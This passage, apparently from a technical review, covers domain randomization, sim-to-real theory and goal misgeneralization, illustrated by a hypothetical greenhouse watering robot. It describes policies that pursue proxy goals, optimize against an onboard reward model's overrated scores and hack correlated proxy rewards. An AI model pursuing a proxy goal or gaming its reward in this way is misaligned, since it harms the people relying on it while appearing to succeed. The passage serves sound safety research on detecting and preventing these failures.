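Two other observations matter more for a year-long deployment than for a run of a few minutes. When a joint broke partway through a run, the policy never quite caught up with its performance on a hand whose joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's internal state may have "locked in" information about the healthy hand, or may have needed more time. They also noticed, but did not measure, that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after getting stuck on one face for a while, perhaps because the policy's state no longer held what it had learned about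 flipping. If they are right, a greenhouse robot that waters only one bench all summer could lose its estimates for the other benches.

### Robots that adapt to damage

Later work has applied the same method to legged robots, with far more variation. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) varies the robot's body. Training starts from 50 legged robots and widens the variation as performance improves, reaching up to 10 million different bodies in a run. The resulting policy can control walking in real robots it did not train on.

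In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) also trained one policy on randomly generated bodies, and gave it a much longer memory than most walking controllers have. They then damaged real robots while the policy was running. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again within two or three seconds. After they cut off the lower legs of another, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to move along with large swings of the thigh. A wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels were locked, and went back to rolling when they were released. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. In simulation, on ten robots absent from training, the policy covered 96% of the target distance on average, compared with 99% for policies trained specifically for each robot. A simpler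 recurrent network trained in the same way covered 37%.

Another design uses separate networks to estimate the robot's condition and to control it. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, froze a walking policy that takes a description of the robot's body as an input. A second network estimates that description from the last 0.4 seconds of movement, including how far each joint can move and how heavy the trunk is. They tested the policy on a real robot, with ten trials per condition. With the front right leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials without the estimates and 80% with them. With the leg restricted to 10% of its range, the success rates were 0% and 30%, and with a 5-kilogram load they were 0% and 50%. An operator can read the estimates, but they cover only the quantities the designers chose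 in advance.

Training can also include damaged robots. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a policy distilled from four expert controllers, one for an intact modular robot and three for robots with missing limbs. When a physical robot was cut in ways not included in training, the distilled policy moved it further forward than the original controller did. On the intact robot, the two performed about equally well.

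These results make it fairly clear that a frozen policy can recover from sudden damage, but the timescales are short. Li and colleagues' trials lasted about 13 seconds in the best condition, and LocoFormer's memory covers at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. A short memory helps in a long run because it never holds more history than it did in training, so its context doesn't keep growing over months of deployment. It also suits gradual wear, since a few seconds of walking are enough to reveal the current friction, whatever it was before. But a greenhouse robot with 18 seconds of memory could not learn from finding that a plant it watered yesterday is still dry.

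### How much a randomized policy can lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, turned the practice into a mathematical problem. They treat the simulator as a set of M decision processes, one for each variant. All of them have the same states, actions and rewards, and they differ in their transition probabilities P_ξ(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. One member of the set, ξ*, is the real world, and nobody knows which. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The sim-to-real gap of a policy is then

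Gap(π) = V*(ξ*) − V(π, ξ*)

where V*(ξ*) is the best return possible in the real world over H decisions. Chen and colleagues ask how fast this gap grows with H for π_DR, the policy with the best average over the set. They assume that training really finds that policy, which is generous, given that OpenAI's hand completed the full scramble in two trials out of ten.

Memory is essential to the result. Suppose one simulated greenhouse has a clean valve that must open for two seconds, and another has a clogged valve that must open for four. The robot's view before each watering is the same in both, so a policy without memory must choose the same opening time in both. If each wrong opening loses half a point and the robot waters every minute, a policy that always opens the valve for two seconds loses 262,800 points over a year in the clogged greenhouse. A policy with memory can try the valve a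 few times, see how wet the soil gets, and use the correct opening time from then on.

The proof follows the same idea. It is hard to say what π_DR does, because training could produce all sorts of strategies, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a policy that they can describe. Call this one π̂ and suppose that its gap is at most C in every variant. Since π_DR has the best average return, its average gap can't be larger than that of π̂:

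(1/M) Σ_ξ Gap_ξ(π_DR) ≤ (1/M) Σ_ξ Gap_ξ(π̂) ≤ C

No gap is negative, so the gap in any single variant, including the real one, is at most M·C. The remaining step is to find a π̂ with a small C.

When the variants are separable, the comparison policy π̂ first identifies which one it is in. Variants are separable if, for any two of them, there is a situation and an action for which the probabilities of what happens next differ by at least δ in total. The policy takes two candidates, goes to the situation in which they differ most, repeatedly tries the action that reveals the difference, and discards the candidate that fits the results worse. After M − 1 rounds only one candidate is left, and π̂ follows the best policy for it until the end. The testing takes up part of the run. A mistaken identification could lose up to H points, so its probability has to be around 1/H, and the number of tests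 needed for that grows only with the logarithm of H.

When some variants are nearly identical, no reasonable number of tests will tell them apart, so π̂ acts optimistically. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted return, follows the best policy for it, and keeps a running total of the difference between what that candidate predicts and what happens. If the total grows too large to be chance, π̂ drops the candidate and moves to the next. Chance differences over h steps add up to around √h, so π̂ can lose roughly that much return before it drops a wrong candidate. The resulting gap grows as √H, up to logarithmic factors, and Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can do better than √H in the worst case.

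For the greenhouse robot's year, with H = 525,600 and all constants dropped, √H is about 725, or 0.0014 points per decision. Chen and colleagues' bound for separable variants grows as (ln H)³, which is about 2,285 and falls below √H only after about 2.4 × 10⁷ decisions, or 46 years. This comparison is too fragile to show that separability is useless for realistic machines. Restoring the logarithm in the √H bound raises it from 725 to about 2,600, above the 2,285 for separable variants. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, also redid the calculation for separable variants and found that the gap grows only as ln H, which is about 13.

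| Simulated variants | Growth of the gap with H | After one year | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, bound of Chen and colleagues | (ln H)³ | 2,285 | 0.0043 |
| Separable, bound of Fickinger and colleagues | ln H | 13 | 0.00003 |
| Any finite set | √H | 725 | 0.0014 |
| Some states cannot be left | H | 525,600 | 1 |

None of these numbers should be used as a forecast, because the dropped factors are large. The full bound for a finite set is of order D√(M³H ln(MH)), where D is the number of decisions needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With only ten variants and D = 10, this comes to about 900,000, which is more than the robot could lose by doing nothing useful all year. It drops below H only after about three years. For separable variants, with δ = 1 and a thousand states, even the tightened bound is more than seven million. The theory does show that,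 if its assumptions hold, the loss per decision shrinks as the run gets longer, because the policy needs to identify its world only once and then benefits for the rest of the run.

Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the set of variants is infinite. Chen and colleagues extend the √H result to this case if variants close to the real world give similar returns. They divide the bound by the probability of drawing a variant close to the real one, so widening the ranges loosens it. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters would make such a draw 1,024 times rarer. Yet the widest ranges worked best on OpenAI's robot hand. The two findings are compatible because a worst-case bound need not describe what happens on one robot, and wider ranges also make the set more likely to include the real world.

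### When the real world is outside the set

The theory assumes that the real world is one of the simulated variants. This becomes harder to believe over a year, because wear pushes parameters towards the edges of their ranges and eventually beyond. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, describe changes of load and friction outside the randomized ranges as a common cause of poor performance after deployment. They fit a learned dynamics model to the conditions the robot meets and train the policy with it. Their two-legged robot walked with a load of 80% of its own weight and on an oiled surface. This remedy requires new data and further training, so it would not be available for a frozen policy that nobody can reach.

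Engineers can at least choose the ranges better before launch. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits them to recordings from the real system. Each recording consists of a state, an action and the next state. The method looks for the distribution over simulator parameters, usually a bell curve with mean μ and spread Σ, that makes the recordings most probable:

maximize Σ_i ln E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)]

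Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as recordings accumulate, μ converges on the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. The proof requires a smooth simulator and recordings made under stationary conditions that include situations where the parameters matter. If the valve never opened during recording, the data cannot reveal a clog, and the method converges only on the set of parameters that fit equally well. If no parameter setting makes the simulator match the real world, the method converges on the parameters that make the data most probable.

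Fitting the randomization distribution could make the bound on the gap much tighter. Chen and colleagues' averaging argument multiplies the comparison policy's loss C by M because uniform randomization gives the real world a weight of 1/M. If a fitted distribution puts at least half its weight on the real world, the same argument gives a factor of at most 2.

For a long run, though, convergence can also hurt. A distribution fitted to many recordings from June will be tightly concentrated around the parameter values in June. A policy trained on it may never practise with a sticky joint or a weak pump, and could then fail as those parts wear, as in the Rusting Pendulum experiment. It seems wiser to use the data to estimate the current parameters, and then widen the ranges in the directions they will drift. Friction, for example, needs much more room above its present value than below it.

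### When the world keeps changing

Chen and colleagues draw one simulator variant at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. In a year-long deployment, the variant changes while the policy is running. A comparison policy that ruled out "clogged valve" in January because the valve was clean cannot reconsider in June, even if the valve has since clogged. Training under the same assumption could cause a similar failure in π_DR, since a policy that has identified a fixed world gains nothing by continuing to check. The broken-joint test on OpenAI's policy may be an example of this failure.

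The obvious remedy is to change the simulator's parameters within training episodes as well as between them. Liu and colleagues trained a wheeled robot under heavy disturbances of this sort, and it coped with wheels that locked and later unlocked. When Li and colleagues restricted a robot's leg or added a load mid-stride, their network updated its estimate of the robot's body within about 0.4 seconds.

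Theorists describe slow change with a variation budget, the total amount V by which the expected results of actions may shift over the whole run. A rough calculation shows what such a budget does to the gap. Suppose the policy starts its identification afresh every B decisions. Each fresh start costs about √B, which makes H/√B over the run. Between starts the policy acts on estimates that are going out of date, which costs about B·V in total. These two costs are equal when B = (H/V)^(2/3), and their sum is then

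2 · V^(1/3) · H^(2/3)

With H = 525,600 and V = 1, the robot should start afresh about every four and a half days, and it loses about 13,000 points, or 0.025 per decision, which is about 18 times the loss in a fixed world. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to H, and a longer run no longer reduces the loss per decision because the policy has to keep repeating the identification.

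The information this requires depends on what changes. If only the physics drifts, the robot only needs to sense the results of its actions. The usual formulation also allows the reward to drift, so it gives the learner its reward after every decision, but no such reward arrives in an unattended run.

### When mistakes are permanent

All the strategies described so far learn by trying things, so they need a world in which a bad try can be undone. Chen and colleagues make this precise by requiring D to be finite, meaning the policy can always get from any state to any other. In their example of what happens without this condition, a policy must choose among M doors. Behind one door it earns a point at every step forever, and behind the others it earns nothing forever. The right door differs from variant to variant, and the policy can't tell the doors apart beforehand, so it has to guess. With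 probability 1 − 1/M it guesses wrong and earns nothing. Memory doesn't help, because the first informative observation comes after the policy has made a choice it can't undo.

Many failures in a greenhouse can't be undone. A plant that has rotted doesn't recover, and a robot with a flat battery in the middle of an aisle stays there. Most of these losses are partial, so a robot that kills one plant can still do well with the rest. But the experiments on legged robots allowed them to try again after falling. In one of LocoFormer's demonstrations, a robot balancing on two legs fell in its early trials, kept them in memory and walked on the third. On a remote site, it might not have been able to try again after the first fall. Designers can include traps, or states the robot can't recover from, in the simulator and heavily penalize the policy for entering them. The policy may then learn to avoid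 anything that resembles one, but this only protects it from traps the designers thought of.

### Why memory corrects the physics and not the goal

The remaining assumption is that the reward is known. Every variant in Chen and colleagues' set has the same reward, and the policy acts on a history that contains only states and actions. The test that π̂ uses to discard candidates also compares only predicted and observed states, not rewards. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the theory doesn't cover the most important error for a policy that may have learned a proxy goal.

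The argument has four premises:

1. During deployment the policy observes transitions, meaning what it did and what happened next.
2. A mistaken estimate of the physics leads to wrong predictions about those transitions, so a policy with memory can detect the mistake and correct it.
3. In an unattended run the policy receives no signal that depends on whether the outcome was what the designers intended.
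4. A mistaken goal does not lead to wrong predictions about transitions. The robot that waters moist plants by the south window can predict perfectly well that they will get wetter.

It follows that experience in deployment can correct the policy's physics but not its goal. A little probability theory makes the asymmetry exact. Let g stand for the goal, and imagine an ideal learner that is unsure about both g and the physics ξ. After a history of states and actions, its probabilities are

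p(ξ, g | history) ∝ p(ξ, g) · Π_t P_ξ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The goal g does not appear in the product, so if goals and physics were independent in the learner's prior, its probabilities for g are the same after a year as on the first day.

The loss can be as bad as that of a trap. Suppose that every minute the robot chooses between a dry plant on the north bench and a moist one by the south window. One reward gives a point for choosing the dry plant, and another gives a point for choosing the southern one. The pumps, the soil and the pictures are the same under both. No choice earns both points, so the robot's totals under the two rewards add up to at most H. It therefore falls short by H/2 or more under at least one of them, which is 262,800 points in a year, however good its memory is. Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to rewards that vary with the simulator's parameters,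 but for a pair of rewards like this one, the extension would work only if the robot could tell from the history which reward applies.

A robot that adapts better can then pursue the wrong goal more effectively. If the valve clogs in October and the heater goes up against the north wall in December, a robot that cannot adapt delivers half the usual water to the plants by the window, and some of them survive. A robot that can adapt detects that the soil is drier than its goal requires, holds the valve open for longer, and drowns them. Its operator would see it drive steadily, aim accurately and compensate successfully for the clogged valve.

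This argument doesn't show that a given policy has the wrong goal. If training instilled the intended goal, adaptation only helps, and leaving it out would lose a good deal of return for little added safety. The locomotion experiments also don't test the argument's conclusion, because in each, people supplied the goal as a walking command and measured whether the robot could still carry it out. The nearest evidence is the CoinRun experiment, in which varied levels made the agent's skill robust but not its goal. Randomization can affect goals when it breaks the link between the proxy and the reward, but only during training.

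### Could the goal be written down, or measured on board?

One reply is that designers can give the policy its goal as an input, so it needn't rely on one absorbed in training. At each step, the policy for OpenAI's hand received the target orientation of the cube and the target angles of its faces, along with noisy estimates of the current ones. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back and continued toward the original target without human help.

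This reply is right about goals that designers can express as a target value for something the sensors measure. Giving the policy its goal as an input worked for the hand because training kept drawing new targets at random, so a policy that ignored the input would have earned little reward. Without such variation, the input may have no effect. For example, the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly carried on with the old task when the written instruction changed. How much of the goal the input contains also matters. For the cube, an ordinary computer program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry out one move at a time.

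"Keep the plants healthy" is harder to express as a target value. The designers could ask for soil moisture of 30% at each of six sensors, but this is a proxy, and a robot could satisfy it by watering only the soil around the sensors. If they leave the instruction in words instead, the policy has to interpret "healthy" as it learned to in training. If that interpretation fails when the light changes between June and December, the policy won't discover the failure by rereading the instruction, because the wording is still the same.

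The other reply is to put a reward model on the robot, a second network that uses the camera images to score how well the robot is doing. This challenges the third premise directly. If the model tracked the intended goal and could override the policy, it would supply corrective feedback, and the run would no longer count as unattended in the sense used here.

But the model would have to stay accurate for the whole year, and nothing on board corrects it either. If it was trained on the same simulated greenhouses as the policy, its training data contained the same correlation between dryness and the south window, and it may give watering there the maximum score. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's critic learned to assign a high value to the end wall rather than the coin. The model also receives its images through the same scratched lens. And if the policy's actions are chosen to raise the model's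 score, they will tend to produce whatever the model overrates.

An onboard model is still worth having when its errors are likely to differ from the policy's. Designers could train it on photographs labelled by gardeners, or base it on a different instrument, such as scales under a sample of the pots. Disagreement between the model and the policy would then be a reason to stop watering and wait. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the policy is right, particularly late in the year, when both are operating in conditions that neither was trained on.

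## Making training reveal the intended goal

Nothing corrects a wrong goal during an unattended run, so the designers have to get the goal right during training, when the simulator supplies a reward at every step. But the reward discourages a proxy goal only in situations where pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal, and these situations may be rare in the simulator. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that when they are rare, ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong goal, but training against the worst case cannot. They then test both kinds of training in small mazes.

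### How a proxy survives ordinary training

A level is one complete setting of the simulator, such as a maze layout or a greenhouse with its benches, weather and heater. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best intended return. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, a greenhouse is 0.8-distinguishing when the best policy gets an intended return of 1 and a window-seeking robot gets less than 0.2.

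Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. For the watering robot, α might be the share of simulated days with a heater against the north wall, and β the share of real winter days with a heater there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, including domain randomization, looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. It never quite gets there, so assume that it stops at some policy whose average is within ε of the best. Now take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, and does as badly by the intended goal as the definitions allow. In the non-distinguishing levels it still earns the best possible return. In the rest, a share α of the total, it may earn nothing, while the best policy π* earns at most 1. So

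V(π_proxy; training) ≥ V(π*; training) − α

If α ≤ ε, this policy is close enough to the best for training to stop there. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average return is more than βC below the best.

With α = 0.005, five in every thousand simulated greenhouses have the heater. A robot that ignores dry plants in those five loses at most 0.005 of average return, and training with ε = 0.01 tolerates a loss twice as large. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the same robot falls more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 short of the best return in the real greenhouse, despite its excellent training score.

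The theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy, not that it will find one.

### Minimizing the worst-case regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret in its worst level instead of by its average return. If G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ, training now looks for

arg min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The maximum is over all distributions of levels, including those that put all their weight on the one level where the policy does worst. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

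If a policy can observe which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε under any mixture of levels in deployment. The bound doesn't depend on the share α. With the numbers above, the robot's shortfall in the real greenhouse is at most 0.01, whereas under ordinary training it could exceed 0.72. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every mixture of levels must be within ε of minimax regret.

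Getting within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret is harder than getting within 0.01 of the best average, because it takes competence in every situation the simulator can produce, not just the common ones. The guarantee also depends on finding the worst level. If the search finds one whose regret is within η of the true maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. A search that never comes across a heater could miss the maximum by 0.8, and the guarantee would then be of little use.

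Hidden information also weakens the bound. Suppose two simulated greenhouses look identical to the camera, but the left pot is dry in one and the right pot is dry in the other, and the robot carries water for only one pot. No policy can get its worst-case regret over this pair below 0.5, so the training objective doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 anywhere else. The bound grows by the gap between this unavoidable regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the real greenhouse has no such ambiguity, the robot could have a regret of 0.51 there and still satisfy the rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret in the other levels after regret in the worst one can't be reduced further.

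Training on the levels with the lowest return, which might seem simpler, produced policies that did poorly even in ordinary levels. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the search stored were mazes in which walls sealed off the goal. Such a maze has a low return but no regret, because even the best policy fails in it.

### How the algorithms choose levels

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the teacher program values every level equally. Methods that aim for minimax regret instead use a teacher, called the adversary, that prefers levels with high regret.

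Prioritized level replay is the simpler of the two that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. The adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels at random, lets the current policy act in them without learning, and estimates the regret in each. Levels with high estimates go into the store and displace those with low ones.
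2. In the remaining cycles, it picks levels from the store, mostly those with the highest estimates, and trains the policy on them. It then updates their estimates.

After each round of training, ACCEL also makes twelve small random changes to the levels it has just used, estimates the regret of the altered copies, and keeps those with the highest regret. In a maze, a change might add a wall or move the starting point. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) points out that this assumes regret changes gradually as the level changes, so levels similar to a hard one tend to be hard too.

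Both methods need an estimate of regret, and regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The practical estimator in these experiments subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return any version of the policy has earned in the level. The other estimator uses the true maximum return instead of the highest one earned so far. For simple mazes, a shortest-path algorithm finds this maximum. For a version of Keys and Chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. Few real tasks would allow such a calculation, but it shows what the method could do with perfect estimates.

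### What happened in the mazes

The experiments used three maze tasks based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner, the policy is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish in non-distinguishing levels, and the network's input repeats the dish six times to make the policy more likely to rely on it as a cue. In Keys and Chests, non-distinguishing levels have three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten and tested each policy on distinguishing levels.

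In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, policies trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold was about 1%. The policies did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish efficiently in the distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skill. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three tasks, so it would be unwise to assume that any of these percentages applies to a new simulator.

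Both regret-based methods did better in the two cheese tasks. In Cheese in the Corner, every version followed the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret followed it in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. By a rough count from the training settings, a run in one of the cheese tasks drew about 1.6 million random levels, so only about 16 were distinguishing at the smallest share. ACCEL could fill its store with altered copies of those few levels.

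ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. A policy rarely earns a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so the highest recorded return was too low and regret was underestimated. The estimate therefore gave the adversary no signal to favour the levels that mattered. The adversary's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have worsened the problem, since simple replay with the same estimator was less affected.

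Training with domain randomization for 1,500 million steps instead of 200 million gradually fixed the failure in Cheese on a Dish when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, but not when distinguishing levels were much rarer. This fits the theorem, because longer training shrinks ε. When the input showed the dish only once, domain randomization was fairly robust even when few levels were distinguishing, so how easily a proxy is learned matters as well as how closely it correlates with reward. When the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, the regret-based methods still sometimes produced policies that found it anywhere, while domain randomization failed for every size of region.

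Maps of individual policies' returns showed that the successes were incomplete. The policies had blind spots, positions where they missed the cheese despite finding it in most others. The mazes are also tiny 13-by-13 grids that the policy sees in full, and episodes last at most 128 steps. The results support the mechanism well, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with camera images.

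### Conditions for using this on the greenhouse robot

**The simulator must be able to produce the distinguishing situations.** The designers don't have to know the proxy or recognize these levels in advance, which is an advantage over working from a list of suspected proxies. But the adversary can only search levels that the simulator contains. If the greenhouse simulator computes drying from sunlight alone, no setting of its parameters puts a dry plant by the north wall, so the adversary can't find one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues set α to zero, ACCEL could not prevent the failure if its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, but it succeeded if they could move the cheese anywhere.

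*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that when two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, the result can be a capable policy that pursues the wrong one. Choosing differently among the same situations doesn't help, so the designers would have to add a heater to the simulator, or at least let each pot dry at its own rate. Episodes must also be long enough to include delayed harm. If a day of overwatering causes rot three weeks later, regret measured over a one-day episode won't include that harm. For cases where no level distinguishes the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that the agent could notice it is somewhere unfamiliar and ask an expert, but it can't do so in an unattended run.

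**The reward must be right in the situations the adversary finds.** Designers usually check a reward in the cases they expect, but the adversary can find others. Suppose the greenhouse holds a few cacti, which should stay dry, and the reward gives a point for watering any plant in dry soil. Under domain randomization, the robot would rarely see a greenhouse full of cacti, so the mistake might do little harm. An adversary could find that the robot is bad at watering cacti, count the missed points as regret, and keep generating such greenhouses until the robot learned to overwater them. The theorem would still hold, because the robot would have low regret under the reward as written. Designers should therefore check that the simulator rewards the right action in the highest-regret levels during training.

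Designers could also try to account for uncertainty about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, minimizing the worst-case regret across possible levels of correlation between the written reward and the true one. It names estimating how often a policy visits each situation as the main obstacle.

**The method depends on a good estimate of regret.** For the greenhouse robot, the highest recorded return is a poor estimate of the best achievable return, for the same reason as in Keys and Chests. If no version of the policy has watered the north bench in a greenhouse with a heater, the highest recorded return and the current return are equally low, so the estimated regret is about zero. The adversary would then discard the level the designers need.

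*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares some of the possible substitutes. PAIRED trains a second policy and uses the difference in return between the two, but this estimate is bad if the second policy gets no useful learning signal. FARR trains a new policy to the optimum for every level it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when training takes many steps. In motion planning, *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) subtracts the planner's score from that of a fixed reference planner facing the same adversarial scene. This seems the most promising choice for the greenhouse, because the designers could write an ordinary program that reads the moisture in every pot from the simulator, drives to the driest plant and waters it. The program wouldn't be optimal, but it would do well in a heater greenhouse, and the robot's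 shortfall against it would be obvious. The program must not share the proxy, because a script that starts its rounds at the south window to save time would hide part of the problem.

Even an exact regret value does not show how much harm a policy does. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a shortfall from the best possible result cannot distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one, and they propose comparing performance with the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose the best robot keeps all the plants in a greenhouse alive through the winter, and a robot with a regret of 0.3 keeps 70% alive. The second robot saves plants if 60% would have survived untended, but kills plants if 90% would have. The designers should run the simulator without a robot in each high-regret level before deciding how much regret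 they can accept.

### Better adversaries, and a trial on a real arm

Many regret estimates work poorly in mazes where a rare feature suddenly makes the task harder. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a key and a locked door to random mazes. Usually the agent can walk round the door, but in a few mazes it must fetch the key. The popular estimates give high scores to levels in which the agent sometimes does well, so they tend to miss these few mazes. Mead and colleagues instead use the agent's critic, the network that predicts future reward. Their score is high when, at some point in the run, the critic predicted much more reward than the agent went on to get. Level replay did extremely poorly in the key mazes with the older scores, but with the new score it beat every earlier method they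 tried. A generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it did better still, particularly in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train.

These tests measured agents' skill at solving mazes. When the concern is an agent's goal, one detail of the method could backfire. The learned critic can overrate unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A robot that perfectly pursues the south window would never water the north bench, so this rule would treat a heater greenhouse as unsolvable and discard it. Some random behaviour early in training might prevent that, and a reference program that can solve the level certainly would. Nobody appears to have tested this.

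*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) extends the adversarial idea to a physical robot. The robot's policy is an ordinary computer program that a language model writes and revises. A second model reads the program and records of its runs, looking for a line that could fail. It then builds a simulated scene to trigger the failure, for instance by moving an object during the run if the program locates objects only at the start. The first model keeps a revision only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one. After eight cycles, the robot runs the program without further changes.

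Across four systems for writing such programs, the adversary raised success in unfamiliar simulated scenes by 14 to 20 percentage points. In a comparison on twelve tasks, adding random scenes changed success by −0.3 points, an adversary that saw only the records of runs added 2.5, and one that also read the program added 14.8. Yoo and colleagues then ran the frozen programs on a real robot arm that had to put a can in a box, with 20 trials per condition. Programs developed without the adversary succeeded 8 times on the original task, and never when something hid the can from the main camera or when the box moved partway through. Programs developed with it succeeded 20 times on the original task, 14 times when the can was hidden and 20 times when the box moved.

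This is good evidence that adversarial variation in simulation can improve skill on a real machine, but it does not test goals. Every scene the adversary proposes rightly keeps the original success condition, and the score records only whether the can ended up in the box. An arm that reaches skilfully for the can's usual place therefore scores zero, the same as an arm that reaches for the can and fumbles it.

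Another part of the study comes a little closer. The second model acts as a coach and proposes related tasks, and one of the weaknesses it looks for is a program that always picks up the same object. After this training the arm put a strawberry in the box in 19 of 20 trials, compared with none before. But the original program was written for a different object, so its failure is unsurprising, and the score again doesn't show what the arm did instead. Recording which object the arm went for in each failed trial would turn much of this into a test of goals. When a policy is written as code, a reviewer may also be able to simply find the line that sends the robot to the pot nearest the window.

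### Choosing what to vary

Designers who randomize a simulator usually start with physics and appearance. Both can vary widely while every dry plant still stands by the south window, which leaves α at zero. Randomizing the window's position doesn't help either, because the simulated sun comes through the window and the dry plants move with it. In its review of robot policies that learn shortcuts, *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes that more data helps only when it introduces the relevant variation, which here means variation in what accompanies success.

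To find it, the designers can generate several thousand levels and record where the dry plants are and what other features they have. They should sample the levels rather than the robot's rewards, because a robot that visits only the window will earn all its rewards there, wherever else the simulator puts dry plants. Anything that predicts dryness much better than chance is a candidate proxy. For each candidate, the designers ask why the simulator links it to dryness and add a cause that breaks the link. The table gives invented examples.

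| Goes along with dryness | Reason in the simulator | Variation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the south window | Sun dries the closest pots | Heater or draught elsewhere; shade cloth on the window |
| Bright light | The same sun | Lamp over moist plants |
| Long time since the robot's last visit | Only the robot waters | Leaking pipe; a person with a watering can |
| Black pots | One thirsty species always has them | Pot colours assigned at random |
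| Afternoon | Evaporation peaks then | Heater that runs overnight |

The designers should make these changes in combination as well as individually. If they only break one link at a time, the robot can do well by following whichever plant most of the cues point to. Five cues that are each either intact or broken give 32 combinations, which a simulator can easily cover.

The next choice is how often to include distinguishing levels, and the theorem gives a lower limit on their share, α. If pursuing the proxy lowers the score by 0.8 in every distinguishing level and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, α must be above 0.0125 before training rejects a policy that always pursues the proxy. A policy that pursues it only sometimes can still get through. At α = 0.1, it could ignore the intended goal in one distinguishing level out of eight, and if those happen to be the levels with a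 heater, the policy will face many of them in December. It therefore makes sense to start with a large share and use an adversary to search for levels where the policy still pursues the proxy, letting it move heaters and lamps as well as benches. In the maze experiments, a large share reduced performance in ordinary levels only in Keys and Chests, and only when training contained no ordinary levels.

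The variation belongs in every stage of training, including any earlier task the network was trained on. Brown and Young trained maze agents on two targets in turn. When the targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. If the watering robot was first trained to patrol the window, and the dry plants in its later training also stood by the window, it might hardly learn about leaves. The order of the stages seems to matter less than their content, since a model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences nearly as well as one that included it.

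Breaking the correlations removes a shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the intended goal. A robot that no longer favours the window may water at random. Emukpere and colleagues scattered five objects over the whole table, so that location no longer revealed which was which. Their compact policy grasped the named object in 2% of trials after 10,000 demonstrations and in 1% after 100,000. A larger policy went from 4% to 6%. With a single object on the table, the compact policy managed 15%, so grasping was part of the problem, but choosing the target was most of it. These policies learned by imitation, without a reward to correct them, and reinforcement learning may do better.

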